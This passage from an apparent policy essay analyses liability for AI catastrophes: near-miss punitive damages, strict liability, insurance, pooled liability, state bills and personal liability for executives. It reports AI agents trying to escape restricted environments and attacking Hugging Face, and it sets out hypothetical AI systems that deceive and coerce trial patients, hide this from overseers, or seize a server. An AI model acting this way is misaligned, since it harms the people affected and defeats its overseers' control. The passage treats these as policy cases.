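Mistaken delays are much more visible at an AI laboratory than at the FDA. Anthropic launched a new model on the day news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Investors and customers can see when a rival has released a product and the laboratory has not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The harm from a mistaken release falls largely on outsiders, and a company's assets limit what it could pay them. These incentives bias a laboratory toward release, the opposite of the FDA's bias toward delay.

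Employees, by contrast, push companies to pause, and a laboratory can lose its best researchers before any disaster happens. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. That pressure, together with the embarrassment of the July attack, was evidently enough for pauses of a few weeks. It would probably not be enough for a year-long pause, during which a rival could take the company's customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to recognise this in September when he discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff, though agreement with competitors could be hard to reach, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

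No American regulator can block an AI model the way the FDA can block a drug. The federal review of new models is voluntary, so officials have little to fear from either error. If Congress created an agency with the power to approve models, its officials would be blamed for a disaster caused by a model they had approved, and they might become as cautious as the FDA. But on Carpenter's account, it matters who complains about delay. Patients waiting for an unapproved drug are scattered and often don't know it exists. A handful of rich companies waiting to release their models would know what each week of delay cost them, and they could complain to Congress.

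For politicians, the most visible error of delay is losing to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected an emergency session on AI in September, warning that "we will lose the race to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*. President Trump said of the pace of progress, "It's going to be fine." A president who slowed American companies would be blamed for any Chinese lead that followed, even if China would have caught up anyway. If he let them continue, he would be blamed only if something went badly wrong, perhaps after he had left office, which probably makes him lean towards release.

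But the blame can shift. Representative Ro Khanna wanted liability or criminal penalties for companies whose AI breaks the law. Two months before congressional elections, Representative Ted Lieu blamed the administration for letting the industry "run wild". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on AI safety and liability in 2024 but was calling for strong national rules by September 2026. By then, the laboratories' own incidents had made release errors easier to picture than they had been two years earlier.

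### Reviewing a disaster that did not happen

A reviewing body can see what followed a release, but after a pause it sees only the delay, because any disaster the pause prevented never happened. Suppose a laboratory holds back ten models until it has made them safe, and each would otherwise have had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. On average, the laboratory prevents one disaster. The chance that all ten would have been harmless is still 35%, and outsiders would see ten late products whether or not the delay prevented a disaster. Executives who expect to be judged only on results therefore get no credit for a good pause, while their shareholders can count the lost sales.

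Reviewers can look at what a company learned while it waited. During OpenAI's September pause, its own agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws in its defences before it resumed training. These discoveries show that the pause had some value, though OpenAI chose the tests and reported the results, but they don't show how likely a disaster was. A company can also keep testing a shelved model, but tests miss problems. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of the misbehaviour behind its incidents.

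A delay can also be judged by comparison with someone who did not wait. Peltzman compared the United States with Britain, where the flow of new drugs had held up much better after 1962. Kelsey's decision looks right because West Germany sold thalidomide and the United States did not. If a laboratory holds back a model and a rival releases a similar one, and no harm follows, that is some evidence that the pause was unnecessary, though one safe release does not rule out a 10% risk. The comparison is least useful for the worst risks. West Germany's mistake left American children almost untouched, but a model that caused a global catastrophe would also harm people in countries that had waited.

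## Making companies pay for near misses before a catastrophe

A company whose AI model caused a global catastrophe could never pay the full damages, and there might be no court left to award them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to award damages earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. The company would pay for both the harm it did and the catastrophe it risked. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he combines these near-miss damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

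### What Weil would change

Most Americans harmed by an AI model today would have to prove that its developer was negligent, and courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or needed such a heavy car. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, so a company that ran the usual tests would probably escape liability even if it should never have released the model. A plaintiff could instead claim that the model's design was defective. But she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to build a reliably safe frontier model.

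The law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts or legislatures to add the training and deployment of frontier models to the list. One difficulty is Shavell's finding that a judgment-proof company takes less care under strict liability than under a well-applied negligence rule. But Weil doubts that courts could apply negligence well here, since they would have to define due care while experts are still working out what it requires. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to search for new safety methods, whereas negligence only requires them to use established ones.

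Strict liability could cause delay errors, because a company would pay for all the harm its model does to others without being paid for all the good. Weil would correct this with grants, tax credits and prizes. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, worries that if strict liability makes it much more expensive for people to insure against injury, the extra safety may not be worth the cost to them.

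Compulsory insurance is meant for companies that underestimate the danger, as NASA's managers did before *Challenger*. Under Weil's scheme, a company could not deploy a dangerous model until an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital instead. The required cover would grow with the model's dangerous capabilities.

Near-miss damages are the boldest part of Weil's proposal. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million altogether. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the patients, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

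### Which small harms count, and for how much

A system that deceives its overseers is more alarming than one that miscalculates a dose. Weil therefore weights each case by how far the effort of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large one. He gives a formula for a single plaintiff's near-miss damages, *D*, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

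*D* = *N* × (*c* / *C*) × (*e* / *E*)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, *c* is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *C* is the total compensable harm expected from the company's decision. The elasticity *e* measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *e* is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, *e* is 0.2. *E* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

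Suppose *N* is $2 billion. Half of the compensable harm comes from deceiving patients, with an elasticity of 0.8, and half from dosing errors, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.5, so the deceived patients share $1.6 billion and the victims of dosing errors share $0.4 billion. If the company had fixed only the dosing errors, *N* would have fallen slightly, and the deceived patients would have collected nearly all of the $2 billion. The company can therefore cut its bill substantially only by making a catastrophe less likely.

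### What a company would owe

American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, a figure mentioned in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. At that value, the lives of all 8 billion people are worth $80,000 trillion. If deploying a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the expected harm is $80 billion, which courts would collect across all the near-miss cases the system caused. Even ignoring future generations, a company with $200 billion could pay in full only if the chance of extinction were 1 in 400,000 or less. At 1 in 10,000, it would owe $8 trillion.

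The figure of $80 billion also assumes that a near miss is certain to happen and to lead to an award. The invented company from the opening section is a more realistic case. It owns $200 billion and stands to gain $5 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 billion. The courts would survive a near miss, but the chance that they find and punish the company is still 0.5.

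If a near miss is 50% likely, the company has a 25% chance of paying, so the award must be $80 billion to make the expected payment $20 billion, which the company can afford. If a near miss is only 10% likely, the chance of paying is 5%, so the award must be $400 billion, twice what the company owns.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | What the company could pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
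| 50% | $80 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% | $200 billion | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| 10% | $400 billion | $200 billion | $10 billion |
| 5% | $800 billion | $200 billion | $5 billion |

In the opening section, the company expected to pay only $0.8 billion because only the catastrophe brought a sanction. With near-miss damages, it expects to pay $10 billion even in the third row, twice what it stands to gain, so it would not release the system. Near-miss damages can therefore deter a release without charging for the whole risk. In this example, they no longer deter it when a near miss is less than about 5% likely.

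Weil writes that the limit depends on how many near misses happen for every catastrophe. If there are 1,000, the damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, he doubts that the damages would make companies guard against the most extreme risks.

Weil's drug trial example leaves out this adjustment. An award of $2 billion equals the whole expected harm, which is enough only if the patients' lawsuit was certain to happen. If the lawsuit was 50% likely, the expected compensable harm was $5 million, half of what the patients suffered, and the formula gives $4 billion. But Weil also suggests that courts could instead use the harm a system actually did. That would keep the award at $2 billion, and the company would have expected to pay for only half of the harm it risked.

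### When no usable warning comes

A capable system might behave well until it had the chance to do something much worse. Weil replies that some dangerous systems will reveal themselves, because their goals are narrow or they act too early. One might scam people for money and take over a server before anyone shut it down. He adds that the law could work without anyone ever paying, because companies only have to expect such cases. But he concedes that developers will take too much risk if they are confident that no near miss will happen, and he mentions FDA-style approval before release as a possible backstop.

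A lawsuit also needs a victim. Hot gas damaged the shuttle's seals for years before *Challenger* without injuring anyone, and Transocean's North Sea crew closed their well in time. Both were clear warnings, but outsiders would have had little to sue for. The passengers on the Alaska Airlines flight that lost its door plug had a much better claim, and so did Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents attacked it. A regulator could fine companies for near misses that harm no one, but it would first have to learn about them.

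Companies might also suppress the warnings without removing the danger. A laboratory could train a model to stop the behaviour that leads to lawsuits without finding out what caused it. The elasticity weighting helps because any remaining victims can claim for the whole catastrophic risk. But if the laboratory prevents every small harm, nobody can sue, and Weil accepts that his scheme could fail in this way.

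A company that would owe $2 billion for $10 million of injuries also has a strong reason to hide what caused them, which is a cruder form of suppression. Settling quietly would not save it much, because a patient who might win $20 million won't accept $100,000, but a confidential settlement would keep the evidence from other laboratories.

### Juries and one-in-a-million risks

Juries would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil points out that regulators face the same problem, because they need some idea of the risk to decide how strict a safety rule should be, and they have to decide before the system has failed. Juries would hear experts from both sides, and tests of the model could help show whether it was capable of doing something worse and likely to do it. They would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company made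 its decision. Experts can use a near miss to identify the right scenarios, but it should not raise their estimate of a risk that the company had no way of knowing about.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a simpler method, in which damages rise by a fixed formula with the number of warning signs in a case. This would leave juries less discretion. Weil finds the formula arbitrary. Many of the signs are also matters of degree, so juries would still have to use their judgement. Weil would welcome a better formula that legislators could write into a statute.

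The estimates could differ enormously. Before *Challenger*, NASA's managers and working engineers gave estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that differed by a factor of about 1,000. A similar disagreement over an AI model could turn an $80 billion award into one of $80 million. Weil thinks such errors are tolerable as long as juries are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to the average award they expect.

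But a company's limited assets turn random errors in awards into a bias toward paying too little. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, and three juries in four would award $10 billion while the fourth would award $290 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that owns $200 billion cannot pay the largest award in full, so it expects to pay only $57.5 billion.

Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. Near-miss damages would be a form of punitive damages, which American courts award only for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the ordinary damages, but in the drug trial they are 200 times as large. Even reckless companies can escape punitive damages, as BP did after the Gulf oil spill.

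Weil told AXRP that he does not expect judges to drop the recklessness requirement on their own. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for cases in which wrongdoers escape liability, but the courts did not follow them. A state legislature could change the rule, and a clear statute would give companies the fair warning the Constitution requires. But Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks near-miss damages may be unconstitutional.

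The recklessness requirement also reflects the belief that punishment should express condemnation. A company could take every precaution its engineers know of and still owe $2 billion in near-miss damages. Weil sees those damages as the price of the risk, but someone who thinks punishment should condemn would object to calling them punishment if the company had done nothing wrong.

Near-miss damages also don't account for how a company's decisions affect what its rivals do. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable, although its decision made the harm more likely. He notes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that companies might also move to countries with weaker laws, and that lawsuits have little effect on governments. If the state took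 over the leading laboratories, most of his scheme would stop working.

### Pooling the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Friedman proposed a way to make companies care about what their rivals do. If a company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier laboratories would have to cover the rest. Each would contribute according to how risky it was, based on measures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI. Friedman borrows the idea from the state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails.

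In the invented example, four rivals as rich as the first company would raise the money available to victims from $200 billion to $1 trillion, half the harm. The company making the release would owe no more than before. But each rival would expect to lose $0.8 billion from another company's decision, which would give it a reason to share safety tools or press for audits. Friedman would exempt safety agreements between laboratories from competition law if necessary.

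Friedman has a good answer to the objection that companies will be careless if others pay. Rivals would normally pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. The commitment problem is harder to solve, because a government might have to bankrupt its whole AI industry to enforce the rule after a catastrophe, and the companies could guess that it wouldn't.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance, caps their liability, and pools some of it by charging every operator when one of them has a large accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Tran warns, however, that insurers and companies may disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

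In 2024 Weil rejected the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI. He argued that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so the law can concentrate on compensating victims, but that AI companies need to bear the risk of catastrophe because nobody can write adequate rules for them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is more willing to borrow from the Act. He suggests charging all frontier developers for a share of any catastrophe, with the government covering losses beyond what the industry can pay.

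That essay is mainly about insurance. Several American proposals would let AI developers choose and pay the private bodies that certify them, and Weil expects these bodies to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before 2008. An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it underestimates a risk. Fire insurers, who paid when faulty wiring burned down a building, had this incentive in 1894 when they backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. An insurance policy could also require a new assessment whenever a developer began a frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights.

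An insurer can be judgment-proof too. Weil told AXRP that the largest policies tend to cover about $10 billion, enough to compensate for roughly 1,000 deaths. An insurer that sold such a policy to the invented company would expect a 1% chance of catastrophe to cost it at most $100 million. A premium based on that would hardly matter to a company that stood to gain $5 billion. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, but he hopes the precautions insurers demand against smaller losses, such as stronger containment and better protection against theft, will reduce those risks too.

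*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes selling bonds to other investors, who would earn high interest but lose their money if a defined AI disaster happened. Five laboratories paying $10 million a year each could raise between $350 million and $500 million this way, at interest rates of 10% to 14%. Even $500 million would cover only 0.025% of a $2 trillion catastrophe.

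Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers sometimes reduce harm and sometimes underprice risks to win customers. He recommends requiring only a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they jointly own. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he is not a neutral judge of insurance, but he opposes the broad mandate that might bring insurers the most business.

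### Charging before anything goes wrong

Under Trout's 2024 proposal, developers would pay the government a fee for every large training run, whether or not a near miss had occurred. The fee would be based on the expected harm from disasters too large to insure. To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers. It would reward answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted, a method known as the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, each expert who believes that most of the others are honest does best by answering honestly. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee.

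For the invented company, the fee would be $20 billion, and it would cancel the release. The government would collect the money before any disaster, so the fee would not depend on a court surviving or a warning coming first. Trout also thinks a fee would make it clearer to developers what to fix. Because near-miss damages are unpredictable, developers facing them might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

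Weil objects that AI risk has no convenient unit to tax. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Trout recommends a fee that rises with computing power, which risks repeating a fault he finds in the nuclear scheme. The government charged reactor operators by their plant's maximum output, so running a reactor more carefully did not lower the fee.

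### A liability bill and a liability shield

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, on 24 July 2026. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) argues that frontier AI should follow the same rule as other ultrahazardous activities. Under the bill, frontier developers would be strictly liable if a model killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of damage to property, or badly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could recover full damages from any frontier developer that helped create the model. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release.

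The bill would bar developers from using contracts to pass the cost to their customers, and it would not hold businesses liable for merely using the model. It does not require insurance or provide near-miss damages. Its threshold would exclude the 100 injured patients in Weil's drug trial.

The bill would make it easier for victims to win, but it would not increase the amount companies are able to pay. Even if it made punishment certain whenever a court survived, the hypothetical company would expect to pay $1.6 billion, less than a third of its gain. The bill should do more to deter a $10 billion disaster, because a large laboratory could pay for that in full.

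Illinois considered moving in the opposite direction. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI supported it (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to either publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, accept the European Union's safety requirements, or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

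Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains which harms the bill counted as critical. A harm qualified if it killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, if it did $1 billion or more of damage to property, or if someone had used AI to create a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon. These thresholds are close to those at which the Future of Life Institute's bill would impose strict liability.

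SB 3444 reached the Senate's committee on AI and social media on 18 February, and the committee had until 24 April to act on it, according to PPC Land. The bill seems to have gone no further. In April, experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass because it was so weak. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if a model killed, injured or severely distressed a child. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different law that both OpenAI and Anthropic had supported. It requires annual outside audits and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties, the Daily Herald reported.

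The case for SB 3444 resembles the case for limiting nuclear liability. Predictable rules encourage companies to invest, and a developer that fears ruinous lawsuits may hold back a useful model. The bill's liability shield would also have rewarded companies for publishing their safety plans. The act would have lapsed if overlapping federal rules took effect, which suited people who want one national standard. But the Price-Anderson Act required reactor operators to buy insurance in exchange for the cap on their liability, while SB 3444 mainly required documents from developers.

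SB 3444's liability shield would have made little difference for a $2 trillion catastrophe, because liability was already too weak to stop the hypothetical company. It would have mattered much more for a $10 billion disaster. A large laboratory could pay that much, so the threat of liability should affect its decisions. SB 3444 would have removed that threat for any developer that had published its plans and was not reckless.

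## Personal liability: bankers, senior managers and AI executives

SB 3444 and the Future of Life Institute's bill both concern what a company would owe. An executive can get rich from a release and keep most of the money even if the company later goes bankrupt, so some lawmakers want to threaten executives themselves with damages, fines or prison. The best evidence that people take fewer risks when their own property is at stake comes from American banks of the 1860s and 1870s.

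### Bankers and their wives' property

*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by the economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, studies national banks in New England from 1867 to 1880. If a national bank failed, its shareholders could have to pay the face value of their shares a second time, and the bank's president had to be a shareholder. How much he stood to lose depended partly on when he had married. Under the old common law, a husband took over most of the money and goods his wife brought to the marriage, and his creditors could seize them. From the 1840s onward, the New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but generally only for couples who married after the change.

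Suppose a banker and his wife owned $30,000, of which she had brought $20,000 to the marriage. Riskier lending would earn him $2,000 but add a 10% chance of ruin. If creditors could take everything, the expected loss from ruin would be $3,000, so he would refuse. He would go ahead if they could take only his own $10,000, because the expected loss would then be $1,000.

Real bankers behaved in much the same way. Banks whose managers had married after a change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing loans that borrowers could not repay. The difference was largest where the wife came from a wealthy family, as one would expect if the protected property was the cause. When the panic of 1873 led to a long depression, these banks lost more capital and deposits than the others. Koudijs and colleagues found no sign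 that the extra risk helped the local economy, since capital investment was no higher in counties with more protected bankers.

This is better evidence than a comparison of strict and lenient countries, because hardly any bankers chose their wedding dates with bank lending in mind. Younger bankers were more likely to have married under the new laws, but states passed them in different years, so two men of the same age could have different amounts at stake.

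The result may not carry over to a frontier laboratory. Bank failures were common enough for a banker to take the possibility seriously, and he could lose a lot of property compared with what he could gain. His creditors also did not have to prove that he had done anything wrong, whereas modern laws on executives usually require proof that a particular person was at fault.

### Naming the responsible person in advance

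After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to show which executives were responsible for the banks' failures. They fined only one banker over the collapse of HBOS, one of the largest of those banks. In 2013 a parliamentary commission recommended a new system, which became the Senior Managers Regime and has applied to banks since March 2016. Parliament later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

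The regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), must approve each senior manager before they start the job. The bank gives the regulators a written statement of the manager's responsibilities. If the bank then breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can punish the manager for failing to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The regulators have to prove this failure. The original 2013 law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that provision before it took effect.

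A separate criminal offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors must show that the manager knew of the risk and that the decision fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect. They had brought no case by 2025.

The regulators have punished only a handful of senior managers. The best-known is Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In 2016 the bank received anonymous letters criticising a man it had recently hired, and Staley tried to have its security team identify the author. He did so although he had a personal interest in the matter and whistleblowers are supposed to be safe from such inquiries. The regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000 but kept him in his job.

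The FCA then asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. In 2019 Staley approved a letter assuring the FCA that the two men had not been close and that their last contact was well before he joined the bank. Emails showed that he had called Epstein one of his deepest friends and had been in touch with him shortly before Barclays announced his appointment. Staley resigned in 2021. The FCA decided in 2023 to ban him from senior posts in finance and fine him £1.8 million. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 but cut the fine to about £1.1 million.

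The ban punished Staley for misleading a regulator, which matters because regulators can do little without truthful answers. But neither case was about reckless banking, and the regime revealed little about whether he ran Barclays safely. Seven years also passed between the first fine and the tribunal's judgment.

A smaller case is closer to the release of an AI model. In April 2018 TSB, another British bank, moved its customers' records to a new computer system that was not ready, and up to 1.9 million people had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without doing enough to check it, although checking was part of his named responsibility. He was not accused of wanting the migration to fail, or even of knowing that it would.

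In its 2020 evaluation, the PRA reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved people's behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey did not measure whether banks became less likely to fail. There is also no natural comparison like the one in New England, because the regime applied to all British banks at once, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the higher capital requirements that applied alongside it.

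In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden. Fewer appointments would need approval in advance, and firms would have more time to apply when they replaced a manager at short notice. The Treasury also wanted to remove the annual certification of less senior staff from statute, so that the regulators could write simpler rules. The first changes were planned for 2026, with larger ones to follow after Parliament amended the law. The proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps, which suggests that the government objected more to the paperwork than to personal responsibility.

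### Guilty without knowing

American food and drug law goes further, because courts can convict executives who neither took part in an offence nor knew about it. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that repackaged drugs and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or below strength, and a jury convicted him but not the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943 by five votes to four.

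John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and found them again after the company had promised to clean it up. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to do so. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that such an officer has a defence if he can show he was powerless to stop the violation.

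Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill from Acme's food. Keeping food in a filthy warehouse was itself an offence, so they could prosecute Park before the rats harmed anyone.

The penalties have usually been light. Park paid $250, and the executives who went to prison received short sentences. In 2011 a judge sent executives of the device maker Synthes to prison for up to nine months. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company, received three months each after their contaminated eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, and an appeals court upheld their sentences in 2016. According to Slabe, the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and it presumes that prosecutors must prove fault where punishment and stigma are severe. A law that threatened an AI executive with decades in prison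 for something she could not have known would probably face a serious challenge.

The doctrine also requires an underlying offence. Congress has made it a crime to sell adulterated food, but a laboratory that releases an inadequately tested model may have broken no law for which its chief executive could be held responsible.

### What weakens a personal threat

When an executive is held personally liable, someone else may pay. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, lets a company reimburse an executive's legal costs and even fines if he acted in good faith and had no reason to think he was breaking the law. It also lets the company buy him insurance, which is why Boeing's directors paid nothing towards their own settlement. The FCA forbids firms to pay its fines for their employees and forbids anyone to insure against them, though insurance can still cover lawyers' fees.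 A prison sentence can't be passed on to an insurer, which is one argument for using prison.

Responsibility can also shift down to lower-level employees. After the BP and Boeing disasters, prosecutors charged rig supervisors and a pilot, but no board members. Prosecutors tend to have better evidence against the people who carried out a decision than against those who set the budget and the deadline. A statement of responsibilities, written before anything goes wrong, makes it harder to shift responsibility downward. AI developers can also shift responsibility outside the company. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

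Personal liability could make executives more or less candid about risks. Giorgos Tsetis, who ran a hair-supplement company and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, argues that liability made him more curious about danger. He writes that "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn’t on the list", and that leaders who feel it make sure problems reach them early. Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, proposes punishing leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems. But if the law punishes executives only for what they knew, they have a reason to stay ignorant, and their staff have a reason to keep warnings out of writing. Liability for what they should have known removes most of the advantage of ignorance, but executives could still be tempted to conceal problems once they find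 them.

Personal liability may also change who takes the job. The *Challenger* case suggests that the threat of prison has the least effect on people who underestimate the danger. A candidate who took the danger seriously might turn down the post and leave it to someone who was less worried. A defence for those who took reasonable care would help keep the cautious candidate, who is more likely to qualify for it.

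Tsetis complains that AI leaders can make billions from decisions while risking nothing personally. Suppose an executive's shares would rise by $200 million if she approved the release in the invented example, which has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. If there is an 80% chance that a court survives the disaster and a 50% chance that it then punishes her, her overall chance of paying a fine is 0.4%. The fine would have to exceed $50 billion to outweigh her gain. At the same odds, a 20-year sentence amounts to an expected 29 days in prison, which some people would accept for $200 million.

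The New England banker had no prospect of such a gain. An executive's position would be somewhat closer to his if the executive's stock vested slowly and the company could reclaim it after a bad decision. This would reduce the executive's potential gain without increasing the punishment.

### Three proposals for AI

Federal hacking law generally requires prosecutors to prove that someone intended to gain access to a computer without authorisation. That is difficult when an AI agent breaks in on its own initiative and without its developer's knowledge. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that no court has ruled on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to frontier models. It finds some guidance in a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further instructions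 from him. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas a laboratory whose agents escape from a test can say that it meant to keep them out.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, the act would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers that commit or attempt a hacking offence.

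When Hawley previewed his plan that week, he spoke of reckless design and of companies that know what their agents can do, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The announced version, with the words "had reason to know", would also cover a developer that had avoided finding out. Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison. But the duty to install safeguards falls on the developer, which is normally a company, and prosecutors would still have to connect the failure to a particular executive, which a rule like the one in *Park* would make easier.

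Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose something much more drastic. According to their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the proposal would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligent system and would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who violated or tried to circumvent these prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

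The summary specifies neither a required state of mind nor a defence. It counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It does not define "broad range" or "easily", although an engineer could face 20 years in prison. Courts would probably read a knowledge requirement into such a severe offence, which would make the definition matter even more.

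Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, would prosecute the company instead of its leaders. He borrows from a 2023 British law under which a large organisation commits a crime if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. His version would require prosecutors to show that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment, so a laboratory could be prosecuted over a model it had not released. The company could then avoid conviction only by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

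American courts can already convict a company of crimes that its employees commit at work, and the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat a company's AI systems similarly. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then make no difference to its guilt. Prosecutors would also have to attribute something like a guilty mind to the system or the company. A trial for Slabe's offence would be about the company's precautions, so nobody would have to decide what the AI intended. The company has the evidence, so it would have to produce it.

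| Proposal | Who is liable | State of mind | Defence | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators of agents | Knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage | No separate defence announced | Damage or loss from hacking |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers of agents | Knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack | Reasonable safeguards | A hacking incident, though attorneys general could also sue over attempts |
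| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or company | None specified in the summary | None specified in the summary | Prohibited development or deployment, or an attempt at it |
| Slabe's offence | A company that developed and deployed the system | None | Reasonable precautions and due diligence, which the company must prove | Harm above a threshold |

### Punishing the release instead of the disaster

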